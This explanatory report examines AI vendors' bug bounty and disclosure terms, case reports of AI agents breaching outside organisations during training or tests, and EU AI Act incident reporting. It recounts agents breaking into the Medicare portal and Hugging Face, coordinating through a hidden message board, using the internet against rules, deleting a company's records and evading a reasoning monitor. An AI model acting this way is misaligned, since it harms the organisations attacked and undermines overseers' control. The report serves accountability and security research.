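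A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still fix AI vulnerabilities. The coding tool Cursor had such a policy, yet the company fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run commands. A study of policies can establish what a researcher may report, but not what happens to the report. Establishing that would require data from each vendor on how many reports it received, why it rejected some and how many led to a public notice.

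### How far policies lagged behind

Piao and colleagues used archived web pages to trace 205 AI-related changes to these policies between 2018 and 2025. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did so in 2023. About 70% of the policies' references to AI date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the AI incidents and 46% of the research papers in the study. The comparison is crude because the three datasets start in different years and a vendor may have accepted AI-related reports under its general terms long before it mentioned AI.

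According to the study, Asana, which makes project management software, was accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020 (March in one passage, June in another). That date looks wrong, because security researchers began using the term only in 2022.

The study also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. This mismatch is weaker evidence about security than it seems, because the incident database depends heavily on news coverage, and a chatbot's offensive answer makes the news more easily than a data leak that the vendor quietly fixed.

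### Four vendors' terms side by side

The largest vendors all have a policy, but the policies differ in their details. Anthropic last changed its bounty terms on 7 May 2026, and Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* date from 20 November 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* adds rules for its consumer assistant. OpenAI divides its rules between the OpenAI CVE policy of November 2025 and the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March. Google has a general disclosure policy and, since October 2025, a separate reward programme for AI products, whose exclusions SecurityWeek reported.

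| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports that normally earn no bounty | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment issues | Prompt injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts |
| Publication | After a fix, on a timetable agreed with OpenAI | After written confirmation from Anthropic | 90-day deadline in the general disclosure policy | Outline after the fix, exploit details 30 days later |
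| Public notice | CVE record and advisory for important flaws in distributed software | No commitment in the bounty terms | CVE record on request for valid flaws in scope | CVE record for critical cloud flaws |

Google's commitment to public notice is the broadest, because a researcher can get a CVE record by asking for one. Anthropic offers to credit the researcher in "any public disclosure we make" but does not commit to making one.

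Only Google's policy sets a number of days after which details become public. OpenAI's original bounty rules required researchers to wait for permission to publish, which the company aimed to give within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent while it works on a fix, with no limit on how long that may take. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until the company gives written permission.

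Microsoft goes further. A researcher who sets a deadline for the fix at any stage forfeits the bounty, and one who publishes too early may have to repay it and may lose access to the programme.

In the economic model of disclosure, clauses that make researchers wait for a fix before publishing lower p, the chance of exposure, because the researcher who reported a flaw is the outsider most likely to expose it. If the clause has no deadline and the vendor never finishes the fix, the flaw can stay private indefinitely.

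### How a valid report can come to nothing

Scope exclusions can deter researchers from looking for a flaw at all, because a researcher who expects no reward will probably test something else. Some exclusions are also narrower than they look. Google excludes prompt injections by name but pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, which a prompt injection can do. A researcher who reads only the list of exclusions may not report a serious finding.

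Vendors can also decide that the product is working as intended. Claude Code has a mode that lets it edit files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers that risk the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on. Microsoft generally pays nothing for a flaw that it addresses by rewriting the documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 for such a flaw, the same amount it paid for Comment and Control, the attack on three vendors' coding agents.

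Closing a report as a "duplicate" can keep a flaw from being disclosed even when everyone agrees that it is real. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general repair for flaws that let commands bypass Claude Code's permission prompt. It warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the repair would cover them. Fixing the common cause is sensible, and paying separately for every variant of one mistake would be wasteful, but the researcher gets no payment and still has to keep quiet until Anthropic gives permission. The terms do not say when the project will end. Microsoft has a similar exclusion for types of Copilot flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations".

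Microsoft's guidelines conflict on flaws that its own staff have already found. The eligibility rules exclude anything "otherwise known by" the company, but the FAQ promises a reward to the first outsider who reports such a flaw before Microsoft fixes it. The FAQ's rule is better for the public record because it gives outsiders a reason to report flaws that the company might otherwise fix silently.

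Low payment has a less predictable effect. It discourages skilled people from looking for flaws, which reduces detection, but it also gives someone who has already found one less reason to accept a confidentiality clause instead of publishing. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws by spring 2026, with a recent average of about $591, DIGIT reported. Microsoft paid roughly $7,900 per eligible report in the year to June 2026, based on totals in eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The difference may simply reflect more serious flaws at Microsoft.

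Piao and colleagues found that, of the 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. Paying less for AI flaws is therefore uncommon, at least among vendors that publish their rewards.

Some of the highest bounties are open only to selected people. Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant affected by EchoLeak, but only to participants in a hacking event between 17 February and 18 March 2026. Anyone else could seek a standard award, which is $5,000 for a critical flaw. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as AI models helping with biological weapons, and researchers have to apply to take part.

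Ten vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample ran private programmes whose scope outsiders could not see. Such work naturally involves non-disclosure agreements, and even the general terms of HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, forbid disclosing another party's confidential information. Secrecy is easy to justify for a prompt that yields instructions for a weapon, but it can also prevent outsiders from learning how many testers succeeded or whether the vendor released the model anyway.

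### Anthropic's deadlines for other companies

Vendors that look for flaws in other companies' software have to write disclosure rules from the researcher's side. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out a strict timetable for reports that Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027. Until then, a 90-day deadline applies.

| | Flaws Anthropic reports to others | Flaws others report to Anthropic |
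|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | Public after 30 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner | No fixed date |
| Other flaws | Public after 45 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner | No fixed date |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | No separate rule |
| No reply from the company responsible | Escalation to an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication at the deadline | No separate rule |

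Suppose Anthropic finds a high-severity flaw in a competitor's open-source coding assistant and reports it on 4 January 2027. Anthropic would aim to make the flaw public by 3 February, or by 17 February if the competitor was making progress and asked for an extension. If the competitor reported an equally serious flaw in Claude Code through Anthropic's bounty on the same day, it would have to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing it, however long that took.

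There are reasons to treat the reports Anthropic sends differently from those it receives. A person generally checks each finding before Anthropic sends it, whereas the reports it receives vary widely in quality and take time to sort. But Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, and it could start a 30-day countdown once it had confirmed the flaw. The timetable it uses for flaws it reports to others also leaves plenty of room for exceptions, so applying it to its own products would not force Anthropic to publish a dangerous flaw when no fix was expected soon.

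OpenAI's rules differ in a similar way, though less sharply. Its policy on flaws in other companies' software sets no fixed dates, but OpenAI reserves the right to publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the other company does not respond or if publication is essential to the public interest. Its CVE policy lists no such exceptions for outsiders. OpenAI also generally avoids other companies' bug bounties, so it is not bound by the terms that bounty hunters accept.

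### The case for confidentiality and a narrow scope

In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published working attack code for unpatched flaws in Microsoft's antivirus and disk-encryption tools. Attackers have since exploited some of the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft threatened a security researcher with criminal prosecution*. Confidentiality clauses are meant to prevent this kind of harm, and almost everyone in the field accepts that a vendor should get some time to prepare a fix.

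The evidence is much less favourable to letting the vendor decide how long researchers must wait before disclosing a flaw. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade before they adopted deadlines. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. This is one interested party's experience, but Google also has to meet such deadlines as a vendor.

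The argument for a narrow scope is that a vendor's reviewers have limited time and cannot fix everything outsiders report. Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may be impossible to prevent all jailbreaks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protection against large-scale misuse. AI tools have also made it easy to write plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. Anthropic reserves the right to close such reports, and Microsoft may suspend people who submit many findings they have not checked.

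Vendors may still read reports that they exclude from payment. Anthropic has an e-mail address for jailbreaks, and Microsoft's reporting portal has an option for harm caused by AI. These channels partly answer the objection, but a researcher who uses one generally has no prospect of a reward and less reason to expect a public result. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track problems such as hallucinations and share data that outsiders can study, but they do not ask vendors to pay for every hallucination.

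Bounties seem to bring in more reports. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research that found this, and recent totals are consistent with it. After widening the scope of its programme, Microsoft paid 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, up from 344 researchers the year before. The use of AI to find flaws was also growing, so the wider scope may explain only part of the increase. Google paid over $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, to more than 700 researchers, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

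All of these figures count reports that vendors received and paid for. A bounty can therefore help a vendor learn much more about its products while its customers learn little. Customers would usually still be safer with confidential bounties than with none, because a vendor cannot fix a flaw it has not heard of. But a deadline for publication could preserve most of that benefit, since researchers would still have a reason to report to the vendor first.

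### Protecting researchers who test AI

After Nightmare Eclipse published the flaws, Microsoft warned that its Digital Crimes Unit, which refers cases to the police, would continue to bring cases against criminals and those who enable them. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered Microsoft's bug bounty, called this "over the top" and predicted that researchers would stop trusting the company. Nightmare Eclipse claimed that Microsoft had earlier revoked the account used for reporting flaws. If so, the researcher had lost the normal way to report privately, but that would not explain why the researcher needed to publish working attack code.

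A safe harbour is meant to remove this fear for people who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the rest. Microsoft treats research that follows its safe harbour terms as authorised under the main US law against hacking, and promises not to give a researcher's name to another affected company without her permission. Those terms include confidentiality, so the safe harbour does little to reassure a researcher who publishes because Microsoft has taken too long.

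Anthropic's version is shorter and leaves more to the company's discretion. Anthropic promises not to take legal action if, "in our sole determination", the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Its guidelines also require researchers to test solely to find flaws and report them to Anthropic. An academic measuring how often the same attack worked on five companies' assistants would have another purpose as well, and so could not be sure of protection.

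*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes broader protection, asking AI vendors to commit not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. The commitment not to suspend accounts matters especially for hosted services, because researchers cannot test them without an account.

Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues went on to propose a complete reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would submit flaws on a standard form and follow common rules of conduct. Vendors would run disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security flaws, and would give researchers legal protection. A shared system would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. The standard form would also help with counting, since two vendors' totals are comparable only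 if both record the same things.

The industry has since taken up part of the legal proposal. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a voluntary safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers over authorised work, and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them over it. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, argues that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research; a test for biased answers, for example, may not count as security research.

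It is hard to tell how far AI vendors have accepted the new terms. HackerOne's record for Anthropic's now-closed disclosure programme showed the platform's standard safe harbour for security research. The entries for both the standard and the AI safe harbour are blank in the record for the bounty that replaced it. The blank entries do not prove that Anthropic withdrew any protection, and its own safe harbour still applies.

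Sharing reports between companies would require more than legal protection. Piao and colleagues point out that many AI products run on another company's model, so a researcher may not know who can fix a flaw. They recommend that the company selling the product either forward the report or disclose which models it uses. Current terms let researchers do some sharing themselves. Anthropic, for instance, lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but they may not tell third parties about the flaw in Claude until Anthropic agrees. Until then, a researcher who wants to warn a competitor has to describe the flaw in the competitor's product without mentioning that Claude has it too.

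## Case reports of AI agents breaching other organisations' systems

Bug bounties and CVE records cover flaws in a vendor's own products. When a vendor's agent breaks into another organisation during training or testing, the fullest record is usually in the vendor's logs, which outsiders cannot read. Several such cases became public in the second half of 2026, and some disclosures included enough dates to work out where the delays arose.

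These cases include failures to detect an incident, to recognise it as a security matter and to tell outsiders about it. They also include failures to escalate, in which staff notice a problem but nobody with the authority to act learns of it.

### Australia's Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs a web portal with statistics on health spending. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. It failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into the Services Australia portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

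In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. The table below adds the date of the prime minister's announcement.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
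| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

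OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the victim. If its staff found the break-in before 12 August, they waited more than 29 days to tell the victim.

OpenAI notified Australia 83 days after the break-in, whether counted in Australian or American dates, but press reports often say 84, as in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The extra day comes from combining the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the notification. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who was in New York when he announced the breach, used the American date. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in the United States.

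OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

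Wanting to get the facts right is a poor reason to send no notice, because a vendor can send an incomplete one. The agent had found a flaw that other intruders could also have used, and the portal's owner did not know about it. Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September, so an email in mid-August could have let it start about a month earlier.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese also called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, because the company had written to a generic address. In OpenAI's defence, the agency had set up that inbox to receive security tip-offs from the public, and the email described what the model had accessed and offered a briefing. But OpenAI could have found a more senior contact, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister earlier in September. Altman may not have known about the breach at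 the time.

The choice of inbox probably slowed the agency's response. Its security team checked the inbox once a day and did not see the email for almost 36 hours. After the weekend, the team began testing whether the flaw was real, and the agency's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The email had stated that a model had already used the flaw, so it reported a security incident, but it went to an inbox for vulnerability reports. Staff who receive a vulnerability report naturally check first whether the flaw exists. If they had treated the email as an incident report, they would have had more reason to ask OpenAI at once what the agent had done.

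Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company offered a briefing. The minister responsible for the agency said the government had not been confident it knew what the AI agent had done until a technical briefing that day. The government therefore shares responsibility for the two weeks between the email and the public announcement.

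OpenAI's private notice was also more detailed than its first public account. The company's email told the agency that the model had created a small test file on a government server. When Albanese later announced that the agent had written files to the server, Novaknown observed that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this.

The Medicare portal was one of several Australian targets. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the models accessed all four agencies in June. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches in August and told the authorities in September through a general email address.

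### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report on its agents' July breach of Hugging Face describes several warning signs that staff had seen beforehand. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and accessing the internet when they were not supposed to.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the store had stopped working. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the store, and they took it offline. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day,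 and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The decision on 27 June looks bad in hindsight, and OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But the responders faced a difficult judgement, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. They recognised that the agents were behaving unexpectedly, but not that this could endanger another company.

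The problem in early July was more clearly a failure to escalate. Responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand its importance.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It wondered whether the agents ran on a jailbroken hosted model or a freely downloadable one, and reported the intrusion to the police. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

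OpenAI discovered the connection partly by luck. On 19 July it received an alert about agents' attacks on its own internal systems, which were not part of the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the address of an OpenAI system had appeared in its own investigation. The address might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but nobody connected the evidence until the two companies shared their findings.

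OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its models to the breach, almost immediately after its leaders learned what had happened. It went public a day later, which The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes was five days after Hugging Face's own announcement.

The contrast with the Medicare case fits the economic models of disclosure. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and held a clue that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell it. But urgency could also explain the difference. Hugging Face was dealing with a fresh break-in and stolen passwords, whereas the Medicare break-in was almost two months old when OpenAI recorded it.

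OpenAI was also quick to report a problem of an established kind, a flaw in another company's software. On 6 July, a day after responders found the damage to the software store, it told JFrog, which makes the store's software, about the vulnerability involved. OpenAI already had a policy for reporting such flaws, and following it did not require the company to admit that its agents had harmed an outsider.

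OpenAI's agents had already misused Hugging Face's site on 26 May, when they found access keys that users had accidentally made public and used them to create content there. OpenAI describes this as the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing a file to an outside platform, but has found no evidence connecting it to the July break-in.

### What Anthropic found in its own logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and found three incidents the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during an exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied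 the test environments. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months or more to notice it.

Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July, after a weekend, and published its findings on 30 July. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the break-in.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident, because the AI agents it used to find the relevant records overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic reported on 9 September that staff had discovered the gap in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing the records for an outsider exposed the mistake before METR had examined them. The fourth incident was a break-in in January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and it went undiscovered for at least six months.

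Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

That result is reassuring, but it does not prove that no other incidents exist. In separate tests, Anthropic found that a monitor that read Claude's written reasoning would have missed one of the four incidents, because it accepted the model's repeated descriptions of its surroundings as a simulation. The wider search did catch that incident, but finding four known cases is weak evidence about unknown ones.

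The September report also corrected Anthropic's July account. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly. It reported, too, that one model had deleted a real company's records, which the July account had not mentioned.

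Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. The victims were better off with a quick disclosure, because they could begin repairs without knowing why Claude had attacked them. But researchers who used only the July report would have recorded the wrong cause. Early reports need later corrections, and anyone who compiles them needs to track which version they are using.

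Anthropic's timeline also suggests that the cluster of disclosures in 2026 came from companies checking their old logs rather than revealing incidents they had been hiding. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare break-in during a review it started after the Hugging Face incident. If these accounts are correct, Hugging Face's detection of one intrusion led to the discovery of at least five others.

### Where the time went

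The table sorts the main delays by where they arose. It includes the German wiki episode, which OpenAI had not treated as a security matter.

| Case | Period | Length | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Detect |
| Medicare | Internal record to email | At least 29 days | Tell |
| Medicare | Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Escalate, within the Australian government |
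| Hugging Face | First internal observation to break-in | About 6 weeks | Recognise or escalate |
| Hugging Face | Alert on 27 June to break-in | 14 days | Recognise |
| Hugging Face | Alert on 5 July to break-in | 6 days | Escalate |
| Hugging Face | Start of break-in to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days | Detect |
| Anthropic, earliest incident reported in July | Break-in to discovery | 85 to 114 days | Detect |
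| Anthropic, incident from January | Break-in to discovery | At least 6 months | Detect |
| German wiki | End of the posting to exposure by outsiders | More than 2 months | Recognise |

The Hugging Face periods overlap, so they do not add up to a total delay. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, OpenAI's report does not establish what the team that noticed the agents in late May did with the information, so the failure could have been in recognising the problem or in escalating it.

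The longest delays came before the vendor knew about the break-in. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was watching these agents closely enough to stop them in time, and both have since extended their monitoring.

A deadline that starts when a vendor becomes aware of an incident would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within three days, with the clock starting on 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. The same deadline would have made no difference to Anthropic's three July incidents, because the company sent its notices within three days of finding the incidents.

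The Hugging Face case also raises the question of whose knowledge should start the reporting period. On-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing an internal system, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board on 5 July. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a company could delay its reporting deadline by escalating slowly. OpenAI has promised rules that set out which behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond and who may stop a test. These rules could help even if the company detects incidents no sooner.

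None of these delays proves that anyone intended to conceal an incident. The strongest reason for suspicion is the 29 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, because the company's security team already had a record of the break-in. But OpenAI then reported the break-in to an agency that had not noticed it, which a company determined to hide it would not have done. Settling the question would require records of OpenAI's internal discussions from those weeks, which are not part of the government correspondence tabled in Canberra.

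### OpenAI's growing list

OpenAI has continued to search its old logs and publish what it finds. Forlini reported that the company had added four more cases to its public list of agent misbehaviour, bringing the total to 19 by 16 October 2026. Most of the 19 date from May or June. The list is not limited to break-ins, because OpenAI's reporting framework also covers other kinds of misalignment, including agents that coordinate with one another or evade oversight.

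The concentration in May and June could mean that the agents behaved worse in those months. It could equally reflect which logs OpenAI had searched most thoroughly, or which models it was training at the time. The list will probably keep growing while the review continues, even if the agents' behaviour improves.

Late detection does not seem to explain the late publication of one of the four cases that OpenAI added in October. The company learned of only three of them in August or September, which implies that it had known about the fourth since June or July. The public therefore heard about that case at least two months after OpenAI did. OpenAI may have told the affected organisation sooner, and a short delay while that organisation made repairs would have been reasonable.

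A review of billions of runs found nineteen cases, but this does not establish that the failure rate is tiny. Many of the runs may have given the agent no opportunity to reach an outside system, and the review may have missed some cases.

### Two records from outside the vendors

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from 122 runs of a cyber security exercise with several models. In ten of those runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against misuse were switched off for the test.

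The activity began on 25 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's report was public by 5 August, when Willison (2026) quoted from it. AISI is independent of the companies that made the models, but it ran the agents itself, so it was also reporting its own failure.

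Anthropic's July report also gave the total number of runs. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 for unauthorised actions in AISI's tests. The two rates are not comparable, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's runs may never have reached the internet. AISI also counted attempts, all of which failed as far as it knows, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins, so AISI's count might be zero by Anthropic's standard. Vendors' rates can be compared only if the vendors use the same definition of an incident and the same kind of test.

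AISI's figure is a rate for one exercise under particular conditions. A company cannot use it to estimate how often an ordinary assistant, with its safeguards switched on, will attack another organisation's system.

The research laboratory Transluce assembled a dataset from traces that agents had left in public, so its findings did not depend on vendors choosing to disclose incidents. According to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an academic review of the year's incidents, Transluce found that agents unable to retrieve data normally had begun probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March. The earliest known activity of this kind had previously been the Medicare case in June, about three months later. Anthropic's January incident came before both, but that agent had been given a hacking exercise, whereas those in Transluce's dataset had ordinary tasks.

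Public traces are also incomplete, because an agent may leave none and outsiders may be unable to tell which company was running it. Probing a website is less serious than breaking into it, so a list of probes cannot replace a list of incidents.

Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the public record is "selected by disclosure" and do not use it to estimate how often such incidents happen. Most of the known cases come from two vendors that searched their logs and published the results, so ranking vendors by the number of published cases would penalise those that searched and published.

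The record shows whether the victim noticed the break-in for only four organisations: Hugging Face, Services Australia and the two that Anthropic reached in July. Of these, only Hugging Face detected the break-in before the vendor told it. Four cases are too few to estimate the chance of exposure, but they suggest that an AI vendor cannot rely on victims to raise the alarm. If neither the victim nor the vendor checks its logs, outside researchers are unlikely to learn of the break-in.

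## What the EU AI Act requires vendors to report

A vendor whose agent breaks into a European organisation may have a legal duty to report the break-in, even if the victim hasn't noticed it. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's mandate is part of its 2024 AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

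The Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the models behind ChatGPT and Claude almost certainly exceed. Both duties apply only to a "serious incident", which the Act defines narrowly.

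### Four harms

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms. The European Commission's draft guidance interprets malfunctioning broadly, to include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. The definition is still narrow because the incident or malfunction must lead to one of the listed harms.

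Death or serious harm to a person's health is the clearest of the four outcomes that make an incident reportable. If an attacker tampered with a hospital's AI triage system and a patient was seriously harmed by going untreated, the incident would count.

Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. An attack that cut off a city's electricity for six hours would be serious but reversible, so on a literal reading the vendor would not have to report it under this heading.

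The third harm is an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so this category matters most for security. If a prompt injection makes an assistant leak medical records, someone has probably infringed data protection law. The Act does not require the infringement to be serious. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains, however, that the draft guidance limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale. A leak of one patient's file could therefore be reportable under the wording of the Act but not under the guidance.

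The last item on the list is serious harm to property or the environment. Under the draft guidance, the seriousness of property damage depends on how significant the damaged property was and how permanent the damage is, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If an agent erased a company's only copy of its records, that might count. Theft of trade secrets may not, because an agent that copied the company's source code would leave the original intact.

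In every case, a serious incident requires harm that has already happened, so an unexploited vulnerability does not qualify, however dangerous it is, and neither does a failed attack. A vendor with the same results as the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, where every known unauthorised action failed, would probably have had no serious incident to report. Pustozerova and colleagues note that near misses can be valuable to learn from, but the Act's wording clearly excludes most of them. The exact limits of each harm are still open to interpretation.

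### High-risk systems

Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the member state where it occurred. "Provider" is the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Article 73 does not require the provider to tell its customers or the public.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (an organisation that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident. If an employer discovered a serious incident in its recruitment software and took 12 days to tell the vendor, the vendor might have only three days left to report it. The Act does not explain when the deployer's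 awareness is "applicable", so the vendor could dispute that the 15 days began when the employer discovered the incident.

A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. After reporting, it must investigate the incident. It must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The duty to inform first is useful for hosted services, where a provider's repair could destroy the evidence, and it need not delay an urgent repair, because the provider can inform the authorities before starting.

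A vendor can benefit from not looking for incidents if the reporting deadline starts only when it becomes aware of one. For high-risk systems, Article 72 partly counters this by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. A vendor that did no monitoring would breach Article 72 even if it never became aware of an incident.

The duty is narrower where other EU laws already require equivalent reports. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, Article 73 requires providers with equivalent duties under another law to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. A&O Shearman gives the example of an AI system that manages a power supply. If the system discriminated against low-income areas, the AI Act would require a report, but a disruption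 of the supply would be reported to a different authority under a law on critical services. This spares companies from reporting the same event twice, but a regulator who counted only AI Act reports would miss some of the worst failures.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the guidance still appears to be a draft.

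### The most capable models

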